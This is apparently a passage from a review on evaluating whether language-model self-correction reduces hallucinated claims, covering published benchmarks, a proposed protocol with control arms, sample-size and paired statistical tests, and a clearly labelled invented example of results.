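Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested models on three sets of errors:

- **SCLI5:** 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, such as 3 for 1 + 1.
- **GSM8K-SC:** 1,313 grade-school maths solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a reasoning error.
- **PRM800K-SC:** 448 maths solutions in which a language model had made a genuine error.

Each error appeared in two places. In one version it was in the model's own turn, as if the model had just written it, and the model continued from there. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replied. Tsui scored whether the model reached the right final answer and defined the "blind spot" as:

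blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's own turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

The average over 14 open models that don't reason at length before answering was 64.5%, meaning they were about a third as accurate when the error was in their own turn. The table shows average accuracy, including for a third version in which Tsui added "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

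| | Error in the model's turn | Same, followed by "Wait" | Error in the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 49.9% | 95.7% | 91.0% |
| GSM8K-SC | 18.3% | 79.6% | 88.1% |
| PRM800K-SC | 20.0% | 50.4% | 62.0% |

The models could fix many of the errors they left uncorrected in their own text. For reasoning models, the blind spot was small or negative, so 64.5% is a poor estimate for current frontier models.

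Neither version matches the usual self-correction loop, in which the answer stays in the model's turn and a new message asks for a review. Tsui's first version doesn't ask the model to check anything. Tsui also cautions that the size of the gap depends on the design and does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

A smaller test with natural errors gave much lower repair rates. Tsui put wrong answers from three small models in the user's message, and the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Llama-3.1-8B fixed 10.8% of its own factual errors and 9.9% of its errors on one set of maths problems, but 65% of the planted errors in GSM8K-SC. Some of those maths problems were at olympiad level, but leaving out the two hardest sources raised Llama's rate on the set only to 12.4%.

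The difference probably arises because a model's natural errors come from questions it has already failed, while errors can be planted in answers to questions it would normally get right. A high repair rate for planted errors therefore shows that a model can notice mistakes about things it knows, but not that it can supply facts it got wrong in the first place, so the two kinds of error need separate repair rates.

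The effect of "Wait" may not carry over to natural errors either, since it barely helped in the experiments by Jeon and colleagues.

### Changing who seems to have made a claim

In Tsui's comparison, moving the error to the user's message also gave the model a new turn to reply in. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, controlled for this by asking for a review in every condition. They inserted a wrong claim into a model's reasoning, let the model continue, and kept only the tasks where it failed to correct the claim. They then told the model to review its reasoning. In one condition they changed nothing else, and in the others they first repeated the claim word for word as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the system's memory.

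They tested 12 combinations of model and task type, with 30 tasks in each. In ten combinations, at least one new label significantly increased how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The best label raised this rate by 23 to 93 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, flagged 53% of wrong arithmetic claims in its own reasoning and 93% when they appeared to come from the user. In a control test, repeating the claim within the model's reasoning had little effect, so repetition alone does not explain the gain.

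The models did not get significantly more final answers right. They often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, which did not count toward the score. Final-answer accuracy rose or fell by up to 17 points, but with 30 tasks that is only five answers, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate effect on accuracy.

Every relabelled claim in the main comparison was wrong, so a model that rejected anything attributed to a user would have scored 100%. An evaluator can check for this by also relabelling true claims and counting how often the model disputes them.

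Given these results, an evaluator should treat the layout of the review prompt as part of the test. Some procedures leave the first answer in the model's turn, while others paste it into a new user message. Tao and colleagues attributed the first answer to "another annotator". A test may give the wrong repair rate if its layout differs from the one a company plans to use. An evaluator should also score flagging and repair separately, because a user who receives only the revised answer benefits when the model corrects an error without flagging it, but not when the model flags an error and leaves it in.

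### Reasoning benchmarks and answer options

Existing self-correction benchmarks do little to test factual claims. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduced CorrectBench, which compares 11 correction methods on seven datasets. Three contain maths problems and one contains programming tasks. The other three are CommonSenseQA, the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, and HotpotQA, which comes closest to testing factual knowledge. The table shows average accuracy across several models for a plain prompt, a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning without review, and two forms of self-correction.

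| | Plain prompt | Step by step, no review | Chain-of-Verification | Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.8% | 83.3% | 83.0% | 85.5% |
| CommonSenseQA | 80.0% | 78.0% | 78.5% | 81.1% |
| GPQA | 18.6% | 16.5% | 37.4% | 40.7% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 86.5% | 92.0% | 92.2% | 91.7% |
| AQUA (maths) | 61.2% | 60.2% | 71.1% | 69.5% |
| MATH (maths) | 75.1% | 72.6% | 79.3% | 81.8% |
| HumanEval (code) | 72.7% | 60.1% | 77.0% | – |

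On GSM8K, asking for step-by-step reasoning helped as much as self-correction did. The largest gains were on GPQA, but only 18.6% of first answers to the plain prompt were correct there. That is suspiciously low, because GPQA questions normally have four options and random guessing would score 25%. If the test kept those options, many first answers may have been in a format the grader couldn't read, and self-correction may have fixed the format. Tie and colleagues also found that reasoning models gained little from extra correction.

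The repair and damage rates measured for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how much a gain depends on the choice of questions. With Chain-of-Verification, the model repaired 52.1% of its errors on HotpotQA and damaged 6.7% of its right answers. It did worse on GPQA, repairing 31.6% and damaging 8.1%. Yet these rates imply a gain of only 0.2 points on HotpotQA and almost 19 on GPQA, because the model had far fewer errors to fix on HotpotQA, where its initial accuracy was 88.3%, than on GPQA, where it was 32.3%.

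A question's format matters as well as its difficulty. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) tested models on the same questions with and without answer options and had them review their answers for up to five rounds. The questions came from two datasets, one about what ambiguous pronouns refer to and the other a small subset of TruthfulQA, a test of misconceptions.

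Answers to open-ended questions improved in the first round or two of self-correction. After that, accuracy levelled off or fell as the models changed more right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions, the models rarely abandoned a right answer but also rarely corrected a wrong one. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that a fixed list of options keeps a model from straying from the question, but that an early preference for one option is hard to overturn.

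Different graders may explain some of this contrast. A simple text match scored the multiple-choice answers, while language models scored the open-ended ones, and an inconsistent grader can make an answer appear to switch between right and wrong. The models were also small or old. Five were open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and the sixth was Gemini 2.0 Flash. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that larger, newer models may behave differently.

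Open-ended questions are better than multiple-choice questions for measuring hallucinations, even if they are harder to grade. A multiple-choice question already contains the right answer, so the model only has to recognize it. Unless the options include "I don't know", the model also has no way to abstain.

### Three-turn conversations in HalluHard

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test of factual claims, starting from 950 questions: 250 each about legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. After the model's first and second answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question, so each conversation contains three answers.

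Outside programming, the prompts require a citation for every factual claim. The grader then works as follows:

1. It extracts claims with their citations.
2. It searches the web for each cited source, refining the search up to five times until it has enough evidence.
3. It reads the relevant parts of the full text, including PDF files.
4. It judges whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

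Reading the full text matters because a search result may show only a few lines of a paper. On about 120 claims in answers about research, the grader agreed with the consensus of two human annotators in 97.0% of its judgements about whether sources existed and 87.9% of its judgements about whether they supported the claims. For programming, the grader checks each answer as a whole for packages or functions that don't exist.

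The table shows hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, web search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
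| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The programming rates count answers and the other three count claims, so the averages mix units. The rates also count true claims with bad citations as hallucinations, so they are higher than the share of false statements. Most failures involved what a source said rather than whether it existed. In the research questions, web search cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but its cited sources still did not support 29.5% of claims. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, so these rates are mainly useful for showing how difficult the test is.

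HalluHard does not measure self-correction, because its follow-up questions are about something new. Suppose a model writes that Fosse won the Nobel Prize in 2021, when he won it in 2023. If the user then asks how old he was when he won, a model that answers 62 instead of 64 has carried its mistake into a new claim. Asking the model to check its first answer would test whether it can find and fix the wrong year.

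Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates generally rose over the three turns in the domains with citations, and they attribute this to models building on their own mistakes. As evidence, they report that 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in first answers to research questions reappeared later. The follow-up questions may also have been harder, since they tended to ask for more detail. In programming, the rate fell, which Fan and colleagues attribute to the tasks becoming narrower.

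An evaluator could separate these explanations by running each conversation twice with the same follow-up questions, once with the model's original first answer and once with a corrected copy. Any difference in later errors would come from the mistakes in the first answer. In a third run, the model could revise its first answer before the follow-ups, to test whether self-correction prevents later errors.

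Anyone who adapts HalluHard to compare first and revised answers should also change how it samples claims. Fan and colleagues checked five randomly chosen claims per answer to save money. If two drafts contain the same 20 claims and the evaluator samples five from each separately, a given claim has only a 1 in 16 chance of being in both samples. Separate samples are enough to estimate each draft's hallucination rate but not to track what happened to each claim.

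### What to include in the question pool

A pool needs questions that the model answers correctly at first as well as ones it gets wrong. Otherwise an evaluator can't measure damage, and a model that changes every answer may look good. The overall gain also depends on the mix of the two, as the results for HotpotQA and GPQA show. To predict the effect on real users, an evaluator should sample questions in the proportions that users ask them. Adding more difficult questions makes the estimate of the repair rate more precise, but the overall gain then applies only to that pool.

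Unanswerable questions are needed to test whether self-correction replaces a correct abstention with an invented answer. For example, if the first answer rightly says that a painting doesn't seem to exist, a prompt to look for mistakes may lead the model to invent an artist. In a separate test with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked about both invented and obscure items, such as nonexistent artworks and real ones from local galleries. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess about the obscure ones. If the only difficult questions in a pool were about invented items, models would therefore seem more cautious than they are.

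Some questions have no answer because they make no sense. BullshitBench contains 100 of these, including one about how switching from tabs to spaces in code will affect customer retention. GPT-5.5 challenged only about 45% of them and GPT-5.5 Pro about 35%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026). A before-and-after test could measure how often a model withdraws its answer to such a question after review, and how often it answers one it had first challenged.

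Recent facts help distinguish intrinsic from externally guided correction. If an event happened after a model's training data ends, the model can't recall it on review, so the best it can do without a search tool is abstain. HalluHard avoids such questions by using research papers and medical guidelines from 2023 or earlier, which models are more likely to have seen in training. A broader test would include both older and newer facts and report results for the two groups separately for each model, because models' training data ends at different dates. The answer key also needs a date for any fact that can change.

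The pool should cover several domains, because the same method can help in one and do nothing in another. Web search lowered Opus 4.5's hallucination rate by 54 percentage points on research questions, but its rate on programming questions was three points higher with search, which could be chance. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, search halved the rate on programming questions but did not lower it on legal questions. Reporting each domain separately shows these differences, which an average could hide.

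Finally, the questions have to be hard enough for current models. Fan and colleagues point out that GPT-5 Thinking with web search already answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, while an estimated 3% of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong. Out of 1,000 questions, 49 answers would be marked wrong, and as many as 30 of those might be errors in the answer key. Changing such an answer to match the key would replace a true answer with a false one.

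AA-Omniscience has more room for improvement. On 1,000 questions from its current edition, even the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.2, would give roughly 790 right answers and 120 wrong ones to review. A pool can also be too hard. In tests by Amatya and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 34 of 1,000 SimpleQA questions correctly, too few to estimate the damage rate precisely.

An evaluator can use a trial run to find questions of suitable difficulty but should then collect new first answers. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, and the evaluator keeps the 60 or so that it gets wrong in the trial. If those wrong answers serve as the first answers, accuracy starts at zero and cannot fall, and just asking the questions again would raise it to 40% on average. New first answers would be 40% correct on average, so the evaluator could measure both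 how often self-correction fixes wrong answers and how often it changes correct answers to wrong ones.

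## A benchmark protocol and its sample size

An evaluator can test whether self-correction repairs false claims by combining the controls from the previous sections in one experiment. The protocol below is for factual questions with long answers. As a simplification, each question lists the facts that the answer has to cover, such as a writer's birthplace and the year of a prize. Without this list, a fresh answer might omit the fact that the first answer got wrong, which would make resampling look worse at fixing errors than it is. The list also allows a majority vote on each fact, but it makes the questions less like ordinary requests.

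### Eight steps and seven arms

1. Choose the reference for truth, the number of rounds, the success criteria and the statistical tests before generating any answers.
2. Freeze the questions, the required facts and the evidence. Have an expert check the questions first. In the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues, the doctor who reviewed the questions corrected 40 of the 160.
3. Save one first answer to each question and use exactly that text in every arm that starts from a first answer. Keep the model version, temperature, token limit and reasoning settings the same throughout.
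4. Run every arm on every question, including those the model first answered correctly. Use two rounds of review with no early stopping, and keep each draft.
5. Remove any notes that identify a draft as revised, shuffle the drafts and grade them all in one session.
6. Record what happened to each fact between the first answer and the final draft.
7. Have two people label a random sample of facts from every arm, without seeing the arm or the grader's verdict. Include facts that the grader accepted as well as ones it rejected.
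8. Publish all drafts, prompts, verdicts and human labels, so that others can recount the repairs and new errors.

Reitich sets four conditions for a valid before-and-after count, and steps 3 to 5 meet them. The items and the rule for success must stay the same, the evaluator must fully specify the revision procedure, and both grades must measure the same property. The last condition rules out comparing whether an answer was right with whether a checker marked it right, because that comparison measures the checker.

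The table lists the arms and the number of model calls each adds per question, after one call for the first answer.

| Arm | Explanation it rules out | Extra calls |
|---|---|---|
| Self-correction, two rounds | – | 4 |
| Fresh sample | Luck on a second draw | 1 |
| Vote at equal cost | Extra computation | 3 |
| Neutral repeat | Having another turn | 2 |
| Reword-only copy | A grader that reacts to style | 1 |
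| Hedge-only copy | A grader that reacts to hedges | 1 |
| Human-corrected copy | A grader that can't see real corrections | 0 |

The vote uses the first answer, the fresh sample and three more answers, which matches the five calls of self-correction. The evaluator should adjust the number of answers if the token counts differ. A person needs to make corrected copies for only some of the questions. If the review includes a web search, the evaluator should add an arm in which the model sees the same pages before its first answer. Otherwise a gain could come from the pages rather than from revising.

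### What would count as real error reduction

The evaluator has to set the criteria in advance, because almost any revision improves some number. These four are a reasonable starting point:

- Self-correction corrects more of the initial errors than a fresh sample or a vote does, and the 95% interval for each difference excludes zero.
- At least 95% of the initially true facts are still in the answer and still true.
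- There is less than one new error for every four corrections.
- The grader's measured error rate falls by more than it does for the reword-only copies, and the interval for that difference excludes zero too.

The thresholds of 95% and one in four are judgments, and a medical service would want stricter ones. Self-correction that meets only some of the criteria may still be useful, but the evaluator should describe the benefit differently. For example, a method that mainly deletes false claims makes answers safer but not more informative.

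Because self-correction has to pass all four tests, the evaluator doesn't need to adjust for having run several. An adjustment is needed when a single success would be enough, as when someone tries five review prompts and reports the one that worked. Holm's method compares the smallest of the five *p*-values with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first *p*-value above its threshold. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a software library for such tests, to apply Holm's method to a published ranking of nine models on 14,042 exam questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant. Chandrahas had only the total scores, so he could not pair the models' answers question by question. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

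### Paired tests and the number of questions

Suppose self-correction repairs 40 of 500 short answers and damages 20, for a net gain of four points. McNemar's test ignores the 440 answers whose verdict stayed the same. If revision had no net effect, each of the 60 changes would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test statistic is:

(40 − 20)² / (40 + 20) = 6.7

This gives a *p*-value of about 0.01, so a split this uneven would rarely happen by chance. With 150 questions, 12 repairs and six damaged answers, the net gain is again four points, but only 18 answers change, and the exact *p*-value is about 0.24. Chandrahas's library uses the exact version of the test when fewer than 25 answers change.

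The confidence intervals show the same contrast. The 4-point gain has an interval from about 1 to 7 points with 500 questions, and from −1.5 to 9.5 with 150. Pairing the before and after answers to each question narrows the interval considerably. If accuracy rose from 60% to 64% and the evaluator treated the two sets of 500 answers as unrelated, the interval would run from −2 to 10.

The same test can compare results from two revision conditions. Reitich had a model revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests, once with and once without extra material from another model. Eighty-three programs failed only after revision with the material, and 11 failed only after revision without it. Both conditions started from the same programs, so easier programs in one condition can't explain the difference.

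To choose the number of questions, the evaluator needs to guess the net gain, *g*, and the share of answers that will change between right and wrong, *s*. A sample-size formula from Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, then becomes:

*n* = 7.85 · (*s* − *g*²) / *g*²

The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gain at the 5% significance level. The table shows the approximate number of questions needed.

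| Answers that change | Gain of 2 points | Gain of 3 points | Gain of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 1,170 | 520 | 290 |
| 12% | 2,350 | 1,040 | 580 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 1,740 | 970 |

In the example, 12% of answers changed, so 500 questions are slightly too few. A test of that size would detect a true four-point gain about 75% of the time, and a test with 150 questions would detect it about 30% of the time. The formula relies on a normal approximation, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. The formula is therefore better for planning a small test than for analysing its results.

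The first success criterion can require more questions than the table shows, because it uses only the answers that were wrong at first. Suppose self-correction repairs 26% of initial errors, a fresh answer repairs 15%, and exactly one of the two succeeds on 25% of the errors. Detecting that difference takes about 155 initial errors. A model with 80% accuracy would need to answer about 775 questions to make that many errors, and one with 95% accuracy would need about 3,100.

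### Claims from the same answer and repeated runs

These calculations treat each item as independent, but claims within one answer are related. A model that confuses two writers with the same surname may get the birthplace, birth year and prizes all wrong. If 500 answers contain ten facts each and the correlation between errors within an answer is 0.2, the variance of the estimated hallucination rate is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large as for independent facts. The 5,000 facts then provide about as much information as 1,800 independent ones.

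Real benchmarks show effects at least this large. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. *LUCID* (Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak, 2026) studied steps in maths solutions, which resemble claims in an answer. Grouping the steps by problem multiplied the standard errors in its regressions by 3 to 3.5.

The usual remedy is a bootstrap that resamples whole questions:

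1. Draw 500 questions at random from the 500, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each drawn question, take all its facts from every arm.
3. Calculate the rates and the differences between arms.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

Drawing facts one at a time would break up the groups and make the interval too narrow. Questions can also share a source. The cardiology study's 100 patient questions came from 89 real cases, so some concern the same patient. The evaluator should draw those questions together.

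Models also give different answers to the same question from run to run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this "prediction noise" from "data noise", which comes from the choice of questions. Prediction noise was usually larger across many pairs of models. On a set of 164 programming problems, two models typically had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing lowered this threshold to eight points, and combining pairing with averaging over repeated answers lowered it to between two and four. Wang compared different models rather than drafts by one model, so the benefit for self-correction may be larger or smaller.

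An evaluator can therefore run the whole protocol three times, each time from a new first answer, and average the results for each question. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, sampling four halves it, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two-thirds. Miller considers lowering the temperature a poor substitute because it changes the model's behaviour and can increase the variation between questions.

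Repeating questions also can't show how a model would do on other questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the broader set of similar questions, which needs a wider interval. A general claim about self-correction concerns the broader set. For the same number of model calls, 1,500 questions answered once would give a more precise estimate than 500 answered three times, but someone has to write and check the extra 1,000 questions.

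The fresh-sample arm also checks the experiment for procedural errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test that compares two samples from the same model, where no true difference exists. First answers and fresh answers are such a pair, so if their error rates differ by more than chance would explain, something in the procedure changed between them, such as the token limit or the grader.

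### An invented set of results

This table uses invented numbers for one run of 500 questions with ten required facts each. In the first answers, 3,500 facts are right, 1,000 are wrong and 500 are missing. For simplicity, the revisions contain no hedges and the grader has detected the errors that people corrected, so the table omits those two controls. All columns except the grader's use estimates from the human audit.

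| Arm | False, by grader | False, by audit | Initial errors corrected | Initial errors deleted | New errors | True facts retained | Right facts in final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 21% | 20% | – | – | – | – | 3,500 |
| Self-correction | 11% | 10% | 260 | 290 | 50 | 3,430 | 3,710 |
| Fresh sample | 21% | 20% | 150 | 60 | 210 | 3,310 | 3,500 |
| Vote at equal cost | 17% | 16% | 200 | 60 | 60 | 3,440 | 3,660 |
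| Neutral repeat | 19% | 18% | 120 | 30 | 50 | 3,440 | 3,580 |
| Reword-only | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,500 | 3,500 |

The first row shows the starting point, where 20% of the required facts are false. The percentages are shares of all 5,000 facts, including missing ones, which count as neither right nor false.

Self-correction halves the number of false facts, from 1,000 to 500. It removes 550 of the original errors, but replaces only 260 of them with the right fact, and adds 50 new errors. It keeps 98% of the true facts and fills in 20 that were missing. The share of true facts therefore rises by 4.2 percentage points, while the share of false facts falls by 10. Reporting that self-correction halved the number of false facts would be accurate, but readers could easily think the model had corrected half of them.

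The fresh sample corrects 15% of the initial errors by chance and introduces as many new errors as it removes. Self-correction corrects 26%, a difference of 11 points, with an assumed interval of 7 to 15 points.

The vote shows how much the extra computation could have achieved without self-correction. It corrects 20% of the errors, so self-correction's lead shrinks to six points, with an interval from 2 to 10. Anyone who compared self-correction only with the first answer would attribute to the critique a gain that voting could mostly provide. The vote still leaves 800 false facts, compared with 500 for self-correction, largely because self-correction deletes more of them.

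The neutral repeat corrects 12% of the errors, fewer than the fresh sample, perhaps because the model sees its first answer and sticks to it. Another turn alone therefore doesn't explain the result. The reword-only copies contain the same facts as the first answers, yet the grader's rate falls by one point, compared with ten points after self-correction.

These results meet all four criteria. If the vote had corrected 250 errors, self-correction would probably have failed the first criterion, even with the same figures in its own row of the table.

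### What four existing tests provide

The next table compares the protocol with CorrectBench by Tie and colleagues, Self-Correction Bench by Tsui, HalluHard by Fan and colleagues, and the cardiology audit.

| Requirement | CorrectBench | Self-Correction Bench | HalluHard | Cardiology audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reviews its own natural errors | Yes | In a smaller test | No review | No, a different model checks them |
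| Repairs and damage counted separately | One model, two methods | Repairs only | No | Flagged claims only |
| Fresh-sample or voting arm | No | No | No | No |
| Reword-only arm | No | No | No | No |
| Claims scored in long answers | No | No | Yes, except programming | Yes |
| People check claim verdicts | Not applicable | Not applicable | About 120 claims | 606 flagged, 100 accepted |
| Size | About 100 questions per dataset | 286 to 1,313 per main set | 950 conversations | 160 questions, three runs |

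None of the four was meant to do everything in the protocol. CorrectBench covers the most correction methods, but with 100 questions and 12% of answers changing, a test of one model on one dataset would reliably detect only gains of about nine points or more. Its main results average several models, which helps, but every model answers the same few questions.

The cardiology audit comes closest to this protocol, with shared first answers and expert checks of accepted claims as well as flagged ones. But its arms differ only in how they search the guidelines, so the audit can't measure how many errors a fresh answer would have fixed. HalluHard has more questions and a grader that reads full sources, so it would be a good base for the protocol, provided the evaluator adds required facts and grades all of them in each draft.

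### Cost, private questions and dated evidence

The protocol takes 13 model calls per question, or 19,500 for three runs of 500 questions. Grading ten facts in each first answer and in each final draft from the six arms requires 105,000 verdicts. Masimov and colleagues spent $51.82 on their whole project, which included checking more than 14,000 claims in first drafts. At that price per claim, grading would cost about $370. A stronger grader that searches the web would cost considerably more.

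People's time is probably the larger expense. Suppose the audit takes 200 facts from each of the seven sets of answers. The reworded and hedged copies can reuse the labels from the first answers once someone has confirmed that the facts match, which leaves 1,000 facts to label. If two people each need three minutes per fact, the audit takes 100 hours. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the intergovernmental International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking automatic scores against human judgments on a representative sample.

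Published token counts need careful reading. On 150 maths problems, Tie and colleagues report 791 tokens for a plain answer and 2,019 for Chain-of-Verification, about two and a half times as many. They report only 533 for RARR, which retrieves evidence and edits a draft. A draft and its revision would normally use more tokens than a plain answer, so this count may leave out the draft. The evaluator should count every input and output token for each method.

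The International Network's guide recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk that a model has seen the answers in training. For stronger protection, an outside body can keep the test data hidden on its own systems, as NIST does in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. AITE's first three tasks concern image analysis, so it doesn't yet test for hallucination.

Publishing all the drafts would reveal questions that are meant to stay private. One compromise is to split the questions randomly into two halves, then publish everything for one half and only totals for the other. The evaluator can release the private drafts when that half is no longer in use. A large gap in results between the halves in later tests would suggest that models had learned the public questions.

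Evaluators should date their evidence because correct answers change. The four guidelines in the cardiology study date from 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025, and some claims the verifier refuted matched a different edition. An evaluator should save the pages used for grading, record the date and edition of each, and include the date in any question whose answer could change. When a new edition appears, the evaluator should regrade all drafts against it. Regrading only the revised answers could make a change in the guideline look like a correction or a new error.
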